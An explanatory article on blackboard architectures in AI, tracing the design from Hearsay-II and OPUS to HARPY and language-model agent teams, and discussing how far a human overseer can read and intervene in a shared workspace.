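# Blackboard architectures in AI: how shared-workspace systems work and how far they can be inspected and controlled

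## What a blackboard system is and where it came from

A blackboard system is a computer program in which independent modules solve a problem by reading and writing a common data structure, called the blackboard, rather than calling one another. Each module waits until the blackboard holds something it can use, then adds or changes an item, and a scheduler picks which module acts next. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University developed the design in the early 1970s for a program that understood spoken sentences. Others applied it to robot navigation, industrial process control and astronomy, and it has recently come back as a way to organise teams of AI agents.

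The design is relevant to AI oversight because it keeps unfinished work in one place, where a person can inspect it and perhaps change it. Systems differ a good deal in how much a person can learn by inspecting the work and how much changing it achieves.

### The parts and the cycle

Corkill's 1991 article for programmers, *Blackboard Systems*, explains the design by comparing it to a group of human specialists seated beside a large blackboard. Someone writes the problem and initial data on the board. The specialists watch, and when one of them can contribute, she writes her contribution on the board, where it may help another specialist contribute. If several are ready at once, a manager decides who goes first. Corkill notes that having only one piece of chalk would also settle the order, but would favour the quickest specialist over the most useful one.

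In software, the specialists are modules called knowledge sources. Each has a condition, which determines when it can contribute, and an action, which writes the contribution to the blackboard. A knowledge source may be built as a set of rules, a neural network or an ordinary procedure, and other modules have no access to its internals. Each item on the blackboard is called an entry, and may be a piece of raw input, a partial solution or one of several rival guesses. Designers usually divide the blackboard into levels of abstraction, so a speech system might have separate levels for syllables, words and phrases. All modules that use an entry must interpret its notation in the same way. Corkill notes that a specialised notation can express more but excludes modules that cannot interpret it. A person reading the blackboard must also be able to interpret the notation.

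Corkill's article includes a toy program with three knowledge sources: one generates integers up to 25, one squares them and one prints the squares. He says the task doesn't need a blackboard, but the program makes the cycle easy to follow.

1. The integer generator writes a new entry, say 3, on the blackboard.
2. The program stores this change as an event and lets the current action finish.
3. It then compares the event with the list of event types that each knowledge source registered in advance. The squaring module registered for new integers, so its condition fires.
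4. The program puts an activation on a queue. An activation pairs a module with the entry that set it off, so that three waiting integers give three activations of the same squaring module.
5. The scheduler takes one activation from the queue and runs it.
6. The action writes the entry 9, which is a new event, and the cycle starts again. The program stops when the queue is empty.

The toy scheduler always picks the newest activation. Corkill suggests that readers make it pick the oldest instead, or give the integer generator a higher rating than the other two modules. Either change alters the order of the work without altering the modules.

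Serious systems need a better scheduling rule than "newest first". The scheduler has to rank the waiting activations by what each would add to the solution, but if it contained every module's expertise, the modules would no longer be independent. Corkill's solution is for each triggered knowledge source to give the scheduler a quick estimate of the kind of entry it would write, how good the entry would be, and how much computation it would take. The scheduler uses these estimates to decide what to run. Researchers call this approach opportunistic problem solving, meaning that the system takes whichever step currently looks most promising instead of following a fixed order.

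The toy program can print a record of its activity (the saved history of entries and scheduling decisions, also called a log or trace), which helps with inspection. At the lowest trace setting it prints each activation it runs, at the next it also prints each activation that joins the queue, and at the highest it also prints every new entry. Producing this record takes only a few lines of code because all entries and activations pass through the same few functions.

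### How it differs from other designs

The design most similar to a blackboard system is a fixed pipeline, in which designers set the order of the steps in advance and each step passes its output to the next. The Space Telescope Science Institute replaced such a pipeline for Hubble telescope data with a blackboard system it built, OPUS, for reasons given in *The OPUS Pipeline* (Rose, 1996). The old software ran on a single processor, although more than thirty workstations were available. Its controlling process also had to store the destination of every message, and when a recipient stopped running, the state of the whole system became ambiguous.

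OPUS uses an ordinary file directory as its blackboard. Each observation has an empty file there, whose name is the blackboard entry. The name *19941105150000-CCW________.U0CK0101T* belongs to an observation that entered on 5 November 1994, has completed two steps and is waiting for the third. Any idle copy of the third program searches the directory for names with that pattern and tries to rename a matching file, replacing the W with a P for "processing". If another copy has already renamed the file, the attempt fails and the program tries another. If the step succeeds, the program replaces the P with a C and sets a W for the next step, or for several steps if they can run in parallel. If the step fails, it writes an E instead, and an error-handling program takes over.

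OPUS is still close to a pipeline. Rose acknowledges that once a step succeeds, the next one is predetermined, which leaves hardly any opportunistic choice to make. The institute gained a different kind of flexibility. No program holds the address of another, and engineers can insert a step by editing a small text file of trigger patterns.

Subroutine calls couple modules more tightly than a blackboard does. The calling module names the other module, passes it values and waits for the result. Intermediate results are usually hidden in the caller's local variables, and the nesting of the calls determines the order of execution. Corkill describes a related problem in object-oriented programs, where an operation on one object can trigger operations on others. By default, no mechanism weighs the cost of these further operations against other work. A blackboard system can instead queue the same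 computation as an activation, which then competes with other activations to run.

In other designs, agents send each other messages. Each message needs a recipient, and Rose quotes the computer scientist Penny Nii on the drawback that the sender often does not know who the recipient should be, or the recipient may have been deleted. Messages are also harder to monitor, because ten agents that write to each other freely form forty-five pairs, and an observer has to follow them all. A blackboard gathers the exchange in one store, provided that the agents have no side channel. But messages avoid a bottleneck in early blackboards, which let only one module write at a time, and the later field of multi-agent systems largely turned to direct communication.

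Blackboard systems contrast most sharply with monolithic networks, which are single trained neural networks whose designers did not divide them into modules with stated functions. A monolithic network's intermediate results are long lists of numbers to which no designer assigned a meaning. But the two designs overlap. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain a running vector called the residual stream that every layer reads and adds to, somewhat as modules do with a blackboard. Corkill also allowed for neural networks as knowledge sources in a blackboard system. If the modules are language models, people may be able to read what passes between them, while each module remains as opaque as any other neural network.

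### From speech research to language-model agents

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used the image of a blackboard in 1962, before blackboard systems existed. He described workers who all look at the same blackboard and judge for themselves when they have something to add. He compared them to the demons of Pandemonium, Oliver Selfridge's 1959 scheme for pattern recognition, in which many small programs each "shriek" in proportion to how well the input fits them. More than thirty years later, Rose likened the OPUS processes to "Newell's demons".

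The first actual blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that evolved between 1971 and 1976 (Nii, 1986, *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*). DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a speech-understanding programme during those years. *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* (Erman et al., 1975), a Carnegie-Mellon report for DARPA and the Air Force, already presented the scheme as a general one. The rest of its title mentions "many, diverse, cooperating sources of knowledge" but not speech.

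Applications in other fields followed from about 1975, and general-purpose tools soon after. Nii (1986), in *Blackboard Application Systems, Blackboard Systems and a Knowledge Engineering Perspective*, distinguishes application systems, which combine the blackboard machinery with knowledge of one field, from skeletal systems, which supply the machinery and let developers add the knowledge. Stanford's AGE, built between 1977 and 1982, was an early skeletal system. BB1, also from Stanford, used the blackboard method to schedule its own actions, and the University of Massachusetts developed another general-purpose tool, GBB.

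By July 1987 so many programs were being called blackboard systems that researchers met in Seattle to settle, among other things, which ones deserved the name. Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues report the outcome in *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems*, published in *AI Magazine*. The first panel, moderated by Nii, agreed that the essential components are the blackboard database and the knowledge sources. It also considered a mechanism that uses knowledge to select the next knowledge source to be inherent, but expected implementations to differ widely. Four years later Corkill gave a stricter definition, under which a blackboard system needs closely interacting knowledge sources and a separate scheduler, and subsystems that merely communicate through a global database do not qualify.

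OPUS would fail Corkill's test because it has no scheduler. Each program carries its own trigger and sets the triggers of its successors. Rose defends calling OPUS a blackboard system by citing another passage from Nii, who says that the blackboard model prescribes no control component and that the choice of what runs next can be made in the knowledge sources, on the blackboard, in a separate module or in some mixture of these. The disagreement matters for oversight because a scheduler gives an overseer one place to see and change what happens next, whereas OPUS spreads that decision over a couple of dozen programs.

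For his panel at the Seattle workshop, Corkill had already listed complaints that blackboard systems were too slow for real-time work, too slow for anything but prototypes, or simply too slow to be useful. The reply was that current systems were fast enough and that better databases and parallel hardware would help. Blackboard systems still did not become widely used, and in a 1991 article Corkill discussed why there were so few applications. He repeated the conjectures of Lee Erman, one of Hearsay-II's designers, that the benefits appear only in complex problems and that a team that has used a blackboard to understand its problem can often rebuild the program without one. Corkill partly accepted the second point and put much of the blame on a lack of commercial software. He had an interest in that explanation because he was a founder of a firm that sold such software.

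The design survived in niches such as Hubble's data processing and video game AI. It returned to the centre of AI with language-model agents, which are language models that run in a loop with instructions, memory and tools. *The Blackboard Is Back* (2026), an opinion piece on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that agent teams that coordinate through a shared document have rebuilt the blackboard, but that very few have rebuilt the credibility ratings, the levels or the scheduler. If so, many of the new systems resemble the shared database that Corkill refused to call a blackboard system.

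### Two meanings of "control"

In the classical literature, "control" means scheduling. The Seattle workshop devoted a panel to "control issues", which discussed how to apply the right expertise at the right moment and concentrate on the most credible lines of reasoning. In discussions of AI safety, "control" usually means the influence of an overseer, a person or program that reads the system's state and may stop or change what it does. It is best to use "scheduling" for the first meaning and keep "control" for the second.

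A system can have control in either sense without the other. A scheduler may choose every step well even if nobody can interrupt it, and OPUS operators can halt any process even though OPUS has no scheduler. The two senses overlap in one item of the workshop report, where Dodhiawala and colleagues list "operator directed" among the ways to implement control, since an overseer who picks the next activation is doing the scheduling.

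### What makes a blackboard worth reading

A blackboard entry is readable if a person can correctly state its meaning from the entry alone. The OPUS file names are easily readable for anyone who has learned the letter code. An entry in plain English may not be readable, because modules may come to use an ordinary word in a special sense, and a person who takes the word at face value will then misread the entry.

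A readable entry may still have no influence on what the system does. An entry is causally effective if altering it changes what the system does next, so the test is to alter it and watch. For example, if someone changes the W in an OPUS file name to an E, the next program will no longer find the observation, but the error handler will. A comment that no module reads would fail this test, however clear its wording. An overseer who relied on such comments would learn what the modules wrote but not what caused their behavior.

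Modules differ in how much private state they have, meaning information that affects their behaviour but never appears on the shared store. Corkill's design permits any amount, since he treats each knowledge source as a black box and counts this as a strength. In OPUS, an E on the blackboard shows the operator that a step failed, but the blackboard doesn't show why. A short procedure that keeps nothing between runs has little private state, while an agent with its own long memory may have a great deal. Even a complete record of the blackboard can then omit the information that decided the outcome.

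### Where an overseer can step in

An overseer can intervene earliest when the scheduler chooses what to run. A queued activation has not yet had any effect, so the overseer can still hold it back, and the estimates that Corkill describes could help with that decision. OPUS offers coarser control. An operator places an empty file in the directory, with a process and a command such as HALT in the file's name, and can shut down the entire pipeline by moving a whole set of these files. The commands apply to processes, so they cannot single out one doubtful piece of work.

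An overseer can also restrict writing to the blackboard, which in the pure design is open to every knowledge source. A rule might confine a knowledge source to one level, or let it add entries but not overwrite those of others. Corkill counts contradiction among the normal contributions of a knowledge source, and such rules can prevent a knowledge source from correcting a false entry.

Editing an entry is the most direct way to intervene. The OPUS monitoring programs have the same read and write access as the processing programs, so an operator can rename a file to send an observation back a step or on to another program. An edit works only if the entry affects later processing and the change comes in time. If other modules have already used the old version, their conclusions stay on the blackboard unless the system tracks which entries depend on which.

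Last, an overseer can remove a module, or knowledge source. Corkill says that developers can do this without changing any of the others, but Rose warns that one missing knowledge source can break the whole chain of reasoning. The remaining modules need no rewriting, but they may wait forever for an entry that only the removed module could supply. The Hubble engineers wrote a compiler that checks the trigger patterns for this problem in advance, and a monitor that scans the running system for breaks. Removal is safest where several modules can produce the same kind of entry. A monolithic network has no part with a stated function to remove, so the overseer would first have to discover which of its parameters produce the unwanted behavior.

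## Hearsay-II: understanding one spoken sentence

Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) lists the 39 steps in which the program worked out one question, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The article gives the program's right and wrong guesses and the rating of each, so a reader can check what a person watching the blackboard would have learned at each point.

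The recording lasts 2.25 seconds. The program has a vocabulary of 1,011 words, and its grammar allows an average of 17 words to follow any given word, though up to 300 can follow "about" or "on". Sound alone is often not enough to identify a word. A listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell", or "rings" from "brings", has four candidate phrases: "till Bob rings", "till Bob brings", "tell Bob rings" and "tell Bob brings". Hearsay-II keeps rival guesses like these on the blackboard until it has other evidence to choose between them.

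### Hypotheses, links and ratings

The designers called an entry a hypothesis. Each hypothesis sits on one level of the blackboard, which in this example is segment, syllable, word, word sequence or phrase. It has a label such as FELDMAN, a start and end time in the recording, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. Two hypotheses on the same level compete if they cover much the same stretch of time, since the speaker can have said only one of them.

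Links join each hypothesis to the ones that support it. In *Hearsay-II*, Erman and Lesser (1978) explain that a word has links down to its syllables and up to every phrase or word sequence that uses it. This lets rival phrases share one word, so the program doesn't have to recognise it again for each phrase.

A knowledge source named RPOL calculates the ratings immediately after any action that creates or changes a hypothesis. It combines the evidence that other knowledge sources have left on the hypothesis with the ratings of the hypotheses linked to it. Erman and colleagues call their method of combining ratings ad hoc and the scale arbitrary. A rating of 85 means only that a hypothesis looks better than a rival rated 70, not that such hypotheses are right 85% of the time.

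### How the scheduler sets priorities

When the condition of a knowledge source finds hypotheses it can use, it sends the scheduler a stimulus frame and a response frame. The stimulus frame is the set of hypotheses that satisfied the condition, and the response frame is a stylised forecast of what the action would change. For the knowledge source that turns syllables into words, the stimulus frame is a particular syllable, and the response frame specifies new word hypotheses in a time span that includes that syllable.

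The scheduler calculates a priority for each waiting action from these two frames and from the general state of the blackboard. The calculation includes how credible and how long the best hypotheses are, at each level and in each part of the recording, and how much processing has been done since they appeared. If a highly rated hypothesis has not become part of anything larger for a while, the scheduler lowers its rating and favors work on other hypotheses. It then runs the action with the highest priority. Erman and Lesser report that more than 200 actions were often waiting, many of which the program never ran.

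The scheduler has no built-in knowledge of particular knowledge sources. The designers added policy knowledge sources to steer the search as a whole. These post goals on the blackboard instead of guesses about the speech. One of them, WORD-CTL, posts goals that set how many words the word recogniser should try in each part of the recording.

### From sound to four islands

In step 1, a knowledge source called SEG divides the recording into segments, such as silences and fricatives, and compares each segment with 98 templates of speech sounds. WORD-CTL and its counterpart for word sequences, WORD-SEQ-CTL, post their goals in steps 2 and 3. In step 4, POM groups the segments into syllable classes and usually proposes three to eight rival classes for each syllable. The classes are coarse, with one letter standing for any nasal consonant and another for any stop, such as P or D.

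In step 5, MOW looks up the words whose pronunciations contain those syllable classes, rates them against the segments and writes the best on the blackboard. The word level then held 90 hypotheses, of which 86 were wrong. The four correct ones were ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN, but ANY and FEIGENBAUM were missing. MOW usually considers about 50 candidates for each syllable and keeps the ones it doesn't write in its own store.

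In step 6, WORD-SEQ looks for words that fit together, because the ratings of single words are unreliable. It has a table of every ordered pair of words in the vocabulary, about a million pairs, of which the grammar permits 1.7%. It also checks whether the sounds match where two words meet. It writes four sequences, which the designers call islands because the search can spread outwards from them.

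| Island | Rating | Position (seconds) | Correct? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARE, at the start | 97 | 0.00–0.28 | Yes | Became part of the answer |
| AND FELDMAN, at the end | 90 | 1.45–2.25 | Yes | Became part of the answer |
| EIGHT | 85 | 0.48–0.57 | No | Rejected at step 15 |
| SHAW AND MARVIN | 75 | 0.72–1.57 | No | The scheduler never extended it |

In steps 7 to 10, PARSE tests the islands against the full grammar. All four pass, including the two that the speaker never said, and become phrases.

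### Extending the phrases

Three knowledge sources then work in turn. PREDICT lists the words that the grammar allows directly before or after a phrase, VERIFY tests each word against the sound, and CONCAT joins the phrase to a word that passed.

PREDICT lists 292 words that could follow ARE, and VERIFY rejects 277 of them. Of the remaining 15, REDDY (the name of Raj Reddy, one of Hearsay-II's designers) has the highest rating, 85. ANY, the word the speaker said, gets 65, and HUGH and YOU get 55 each. CONCAT writes ARE REDDY with a rating of 91 and ARE ANY with 86. An observer who stopped the program here and trusted the ratings would get the beginning of the sentence wrong.

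The scheduler's strategy is cautious, so it delays extending either phrase and also tries phrases that look almost as good as the best one. At step 14 it turns to the other end of the sentence, where PREDICT finds 100 words that could come before AND FELDMAN. VERIFY accepts 24 of them. FEIGENBAUM has the highest rating, 80, followed by WEIZENBAUM, ULLMAN, NORMAN and NEWBORN at 70.

EIGHT fails at the next step because the program drops a phrase if all the predicted words on one side fail. According to the step list, VERIFY accepts NINE after EIGHT, at 80, but rejects SEVEN, the only word PREDICT offers before EIGHT. The article's commentary misreports this step, saying that VERIFY accepted neither word.

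CONCAT now writes FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN, rated 85, and the scheduler stays with this phrase and its extensions until step 25. It leaves ARE REDDY waiting, although that phrase is rated higher. Erman and colleagues explain in a footnote that priority also depends on length. FEIGENBAUM covers 0.78 seconds of the recording and REDDY only 0.26, so FEIGENBAUM, rated 80, is a better prospect than REDDY, rated 85.

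PREDICT then offers eight words that could come before FEIGENBAUM, and VERIFY rejects only DISCUSS. CONCAT builds four longer phrases from the rest. The correct phrase, which begins with BY, scores 84, and the three wrong ones, which begin with ABOUT, CITE and NOT, score 83 each.

The ratings diverge one word further back. Only WHAT could come before ABOUT, and VERIFY rates it 10. The best word before CITE is THESE, at 25. Before BY, VERIFY finds ANY, at 65, which it had already put on the blackboard when testing the words after ARE. CONCAT attaches ANY to the phrase and detects that the same word hypothesis also ends the phrase ARE ANY. It merges the two phrases into ARE ANY BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN, with a rating of 85. This merger is the example's clearest gain from the shared store, because one entry connected work that began at opposite ends of the sentence. Erman and colleagues say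 that such mergers happened in about half of the runs with this grammar, and that about 80% of the mergers produced a correct phrase.

### Deciding when to stop

By step 25, the program has found the right sentence but has not yet ruled out a better one. At step 26, a knowledge source named STOP tests every other phrase on the blackboard. It fills the rest of the recording with the best words already on the blackboard, ignoring the grammar, and checks whether the result could beat the complete sentence. If even this generous estimate falls short, STOP discards the phrase. It discards several dozen hypotheses this way. From then on, RPOL applies the same test to each new hypothesis.

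Hearsay-II explores the surviving rival phrases in steps 27 to 37. ARE REDDY CITED BY reaches a rating of 80, but PREDICT can offer only ANY as the next word, and ANY is rated 30 this time because it would have to lie in a different part of the recording. ARE HUGH leads to NAGEL, rated 40, and ARE YOU leads to REGULARLY, rated 25. When no waiting action has a high enough priority, STOP ends the search and accepts the complete sentence. SEMANT, the last knowledge source in the list, turns the sentence into a database query that narrows an earlier set of papers to those by the two authors.

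If the program instead runs out of its allotted time or memory, it selects several of its best phrases, preferring long ones that overlap little, and SEMANT makes the most consistent interpretation it can from these fragments.

### Direct calls in a rival system

STOP relies on a rule of thumb because the scheduler can assume so little about the other modules. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) made the opposite choice in HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), built in the same DARPA programme. HWIM also first scans for likely words and then extends the most promising phrases. But its control module calls the grammar and word-matching modules directly, as subroutines, and they exchange data in formats specific to those modules.

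BBN's programmers could therefore build facts about the modules into the scheduler. For example, the word matcher would never rate a predicted word above the best word from the initial scan of the same stretch. One of their scheduling strategies uses this fact to guarantee that the first complete sentence has the highest rating the program could reach. Hearsay-II offers no such guarantee. The guarantee can require a lot of extra search, and the highest-rated sentence may still be wrong. HWIM misunderstood 56% of its test sentences, but it had a different task and a much less restrictive grammar than Hearsay-II, so the figure doesn't show that direct calls are worse.

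The two teams also planned development differently. BBN started with people doing the work of unfinished components and replaced them with programs one by one, so how the components interacted was fairly settled by the time the whole system ran. The Hearsay-II team expected its modules to keep changing, and in three years it developed about 40 knowledge sources. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, objected that communicating only indirectly removes many opportunities for modules to guide one another.

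Each design makes different things easy to inspect. The code of HWIM's control module shows which module calls which, but a reader has to learn several data formats to follow what passes between them. In Hearsay-II, all levels share one format, so one display program can show any hypothesis. But the order of events depends on the data, so a reader has to run the program to see it.

### Where opportunistic scheduling helped and where it failed

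In the first of two experiments on the scheduler, Erman and colleagues compared it with a version that did not order the work. That version ran every condition that applied, then every action those conditions had triggered, and then started again. It had a word-for-word error rate of 48%, compared with 29% for the opportunistic scheduler, which also took less than half the processing time.

The second experiment compared searches that spread from islands anywhere in the sentence with searches that moved from left to right. The island version had an error rate of 33%, compared with 53% for the left-to-right version. On the sentences that both versions recognised, the island version used 70% as much processing.

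This comparison changed both the length and the position of the starting point. The island version started from sequences of several words, while the left-to-right version started from single words at the beginning of the sentence. BBN and the Stanford group, which both used single-word islands, found that some left-to-right strategies beat islands. Single-word islands also did badly in Hearsay-II. Some of the improvement may therefore come from longer starting points rather than the freedom to start anywhere. The designers also warn that the experiments used various vocabularies, grammars and program versions, so their error rates are not comparable with each other or with the final result.

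Opportunism did harm at the lower levels. The first complete version of Hearsay-II, which ran in January 1976, used it throughout. As soon as a promising segment or syllable appeared, other knowledge sources could start building on it. That version got more than 90% of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words.

The designers traced part of the trouble to the low-level ratings, which were too inaccurate to show which guess deserved attention first. MOW missed about a quarter of the words the speaker had said. A correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average, against 20 or so wrong ones. A search that pursued only the highest-rated words would often have started from wrong ones.

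If information can arrive in any order, each knowledge source also needs extra code to check whether a late arrival overturns one of its earlier decisions, and to repair whatever followed from that decision. Erman and Lesser conclude that this kind of control is worthwhile only where the ratings are reliable and the alternatives either are very numerous or take a lot of computation to test.

The September 1976 version therefore completes each low level before starting the next, as in steps 1, 4 and 5 of the example. Opportunistic search begins only after WORD-SEQ has produced its islands. Accuracy rose greatly, but the change in scheduling cannot account for all of the improvement, because the designers had also replaced nearly all the knowledge sources, and WORD-SEQ itself was new.

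### The result on 23 sentences

At the end of 1976, the team tested Hearsay-II on 23 sentences that were new to it. The program got at least one word wrong in 19% of them but produced the wrong database query for only 9%, because an error in a minor word often leaves the query unchanged.

The 9% error rate represents two of 23 sentences, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 28%. All the sentences came from one speaker, and the team had tuned the program to that speaker's voice with 20 to 30 training sentences. DARPA had asked for less than 10% semantic error with many speakers. In the official test in September, a less restrictive grammar raised the error from 9% to 26%. HARPY, which solved the same task with one compiled network, did better on the same test data.

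These numbers show that the architecture could work with a narrow grammar and a familiar voice, but they are too few to show how often an observer could have relied on its conclusions.

### What an observer could read

The upper levels of the blackboard are easy to read. A hypothesis there amounts to a claim such as "the speaker said FEIGENBAUM between 0.72 and 1.50 seconds", and the blackboard also holds competing hypotheses with their ratings. A person could follow the links from the final sentence down to its words and then to the sounds that supported them. Erman and Lesser report that the September version never deleted a hypothesis or revised its credibility, but created new hypotheses instead. Abandoned guesses could therefore still be inspected.

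The blackboard shows much less of how a knowledge source reached its result. In their 1975 report, Erman et al. called the creation and modification of hypotheses the "exclusive means of communication" among knowledge sources, but this rule did not limit what each source could store privately. In their 1980 article, Erman and colleagues acknowledge that most knowledge sources had private data structures, including the word recogniser's pronunciation networks and WORD-SEQ's table of pairs. The team had tried to move this internal work onto the blackboard, but the attempts either failed completely or slowed the program intolerably.

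An early version of the grammar module kept its partial analyses on the blackboard, where anyone could have inspected them. After the team moved them into a private structure designed for the purpose, the module ran about 100 times faster. The work of checking a word against the sound also moved off the blackboard. In the January version, this took between ten and a hundred separate actions, each of which left results on the blackboard. In the September version, VERIFY did it in one action and left only the final result. When VERIFY rejected DISCUSS, an observer could have seen that the word failed but not which sounds had counted against it.

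Even the list of rejected words was harder to read than it could have been. PREDICT could propose several hundred words for one phrase, and creating a separate hypothesis for each would have been too inefficient, so the team stored them in a single attribute of the phrase. Any knowledge source could create a new attribute like this one, provided the modules that used it agreed on its name and format. An observer who didn't know about the agreement could see the data but not interpret it.

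Some information did not pass through the blackboard. When VERIFY tested a predicted word, it first checked the blackboard for it and then searched the private store where MOW kept the candidates it hadn't written there. This broke the rule of 1975. The example's central word, FEIGENBAUM, was absent from the blackboard after step 5 and appeared only when VERIFY accepted it at step 14. VERIFY may have found it in MOW's store or matched it directly against the sound, and the published list does not show which. Knowledge sources in the same program module could also share code and built-in data.

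Each hypothesis held information about its own state but hardly any about the network of hypotheses linked below it. A phrase might depend on one word that the program had fully checked, another it had partly checked and a third it hadn't checked at all, but the phrase's entry did not make this plain. Erman and Lesser regard this as a basic fault because the scheduler could not easily determine how much a waiting action mattered to the whole interpretation. A person would have had to trace the network link by link to find out.

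An observer could not learn from the blackboard alone why the program did one thing before another, because the priorities and the queues of waiting actions were in separate data structures. Later systems tried to close this gap by recording scheduling decisions as blackboard entries. Erman and colleagues also edited the record of the 39 steps, leaving out the runs of the conditions and of RPOL and every action the scheduler never chose, and changing a few minor details for clarity.

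### What happened when someone changed an entry

The goals on the blackboard affected how the program searched. The team made the search run from left to right by making a trivial change to WORD-CTL so that it posted goals only for the start of the recording. They could also disable any knowledge source while the program was running. An overseer with access to the goals could have redirected the search without changing the modules that recognised words.

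Changing a rating would have had less effect. Erman and colleagues list among the design's benefits that a change to a shared partial result spreads to everything built on it. The January version recalculated ratings in this way, but according to Erman and Lesser, the successful September version did not use the ability. So if someone had lowered the rating of REDDY after CONCAT had written ARE REDDY, the phrase would have kept its rating of 91, even though the links needed to correct it existed.

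The designers discovered by accident that the program coped well with inconsistent entries. They had simulated an early version of Hearsay-II on several processors at once, with locks to stop one knowledge source from changing data that another was still using. When they switched the locks off, the program was just as accurate. A change to an entry usually triggered the affected knowledge source again, and other knowledge sources with different evidence often corrected the remaining errors. That version could probably have recovered from an overseer's mistaken edit in the same way, but it might also have undone a correct one.

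## HARPY: the same task solved by one compiled network

HARPY handled the same kind of question as Hearsay-II, with the same 1,011 words and the same grammar, but it had no blackboard and no scheduler. A separate program built a single network in advance from the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how neighbouring words run together. HARPY then searched this network for the path that best matched the recording.

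Both systems came from Carnegie-Mellon, and HARPY was partly descended from a blackboard design. Bruce Lowerre's doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), presents HARPY as the result of comparing two earlier programs, Hearsay-I and Dragon. Hearsay-I already used a blackboard and pursued the best-looking partial sentence first. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, held all its knowledge in one network and followed every possible path at once. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong on average and Hearsay-I 69%, but Dragon ran about five to ten times slower. Lowerre kept the single network and looked for a way to avoid searching all of it.

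### Compiling the network

HARPY used the same programs as Hearsay-II to measure the sound and cut it into segments, because this work has to start afresh with each recording. The compiler dealt with the rest. Erman and colleagues illustrate it with a toy grammar that has three rules:

- A sentence is either "please help" followed by M, or "please show" followed by M and then Q.
- M is "me" or "us".
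- Q is "everything" or "something".

The grammar allows six sentences, from "please help me" to "please show us something".

The compiler first turns the grammar into a network of words. PLEASE leads to HELP and SHOW, and each of these leads to ME and US. A sentence with HELP ends there, while one with SHOW continues to EVERYTHING or SOMETHING. If HELP and SHOW each have their own copies of ME and US, the network needs nine word nodes. Sharing one ME and one US would save two nodes, but the network would then also accept "please help me everything". HARPY's compiler took shortcuts to keep the network small, and Erman and colleagues acknowledge that these could lose some of the grammar's restrictions.

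The compiler then replaces each word with a copy of its pronunciation graph. The graph's nodes are labels for speech sounds, and its branches cover the different ways people say the word. Where two words meet, the compiler applies juncture rules, which rewrite the graphs to allow for sounds that change at the boundary. For example, many speakers blend the end of "please" into the beginning of "show". Lowerre points out in his thesis that applying these rules in advance saves the program from applying them repeatedly during recognition.

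Each node in the finished network is labeled with one sound segment, and each path from the start node to the end node represents one acceptable utterance. The network for the full task had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile on a PDP-10 computer.

### Finding the best path

HARPY processes the recording in order, one segment at a time. Some nodes are active at each step, and each has a score for the best path that leads to it. For the next segment, HARPY takes every node that can follow an active one, scores how well its label matches the sound, and adds this to the score of the path so far. If several paths reach the same node, it keeps only the best. It then drops every path whose score is worse than the best score by more than a fixed margin. This method is called beam search, and the margin is the beam width.

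The toy grammar shows why the margin matters. Suppose someone says "please show us something" but mumbles "show". The scores below are invented penalties, so lower is better, and the margin is 4. For brevity, the example moves one word at a time, whereas HARPY moved by segments.

| Word spoken | Paths and total penalties | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| please | PLEASE 1 | None |
| show | PLEASE HELP 4, PLEASE SHOW 5 | None |
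| us | PLEASE HELP US 5, PLEASE SHOW US 6, PLEASE HELP ME 10, PLEASE SHOW ME 11 | Both paths with ME |
| something | PLEASE SHOW US SOMETHING 8, PLEASE SHOW US EVERYTHING 13 | The path with EVERYTHING |

After the second word, the wrong path is ahead. A program that kept only the highest-scoring path would choose HELP and then be unable to match the last word. HARPY keeps SHOW because it is only one point behind. PLEASE HELP US leads until the third word but is dropped at the fourth, since the grammar allows nothing after it.

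The example also shows how the compiler could introduce an error by merging nodes carelessly. If HELP and SHOW shared a single US node, the two paths would meet there and HARPY would keep only the better one, which goes through HELP. The result would be "please help us something", which the grammar forbids.

HARPY kept every path within the margin, so the search was quick when one path was clearly ahead and slower when the sound was difficult and many paths were close. Typically it had to match only about 3% of the nodes. The developers set the margin by trial and error, and HARPY could not recover a correct path that fell too far behind, so unlike Dragon it could not guarantee the best answer. But it worked through to the end of the recording and stopped there, without having to go back over earlier segments and without needing Hearsay-II's rules for choosing the next action or deciding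 when to stop.

### The 1976 results

Erman and colleagues reproduce a chart of the results at the official end of the DARPA programme in September 1976. These are its figures for the grammar that both systems used:

| | HARPY | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 184 | 22 |
| Speakers | Three men, two women | One man |
| Semantic error | 5% | 9% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | 28 | 85 |

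The count of 184 is slightly uncertain because the digits are damaged in a scan of the chart, but it fits an error rate of 5%, which would be nine sentences. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the steering committee's summary of the programme, also mentions the five speakers and reports that HARPY got 91% of sentences right.

HARPY was the only system that clearly met DARPA's targets. The target for computation was generous, at about 300 million instructions per second of speech. Both Carnegie-Mellon systems came in well below it, but they were still slow by everyday standards. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned history, reports that HARPY took 80 times as long as the speech itself on its computer. At that rate, the 2.25-second question about Feigenbaum and Feldman would have taken three minutes to process.

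Erman and colleagues call the two systems' results directly comparable because the tasks and test data were the same. That is hard to accept without qualification, since the counts in the chart mean that at most 22 of HARPY's 184 sentences can have been in Hearsay-II's test. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate also represents only two errors, and the plausible range for HARPY's true error rate, about 2% to 9%, lies entirely within the much wider range for Hearsay-II. On these numbers alone, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

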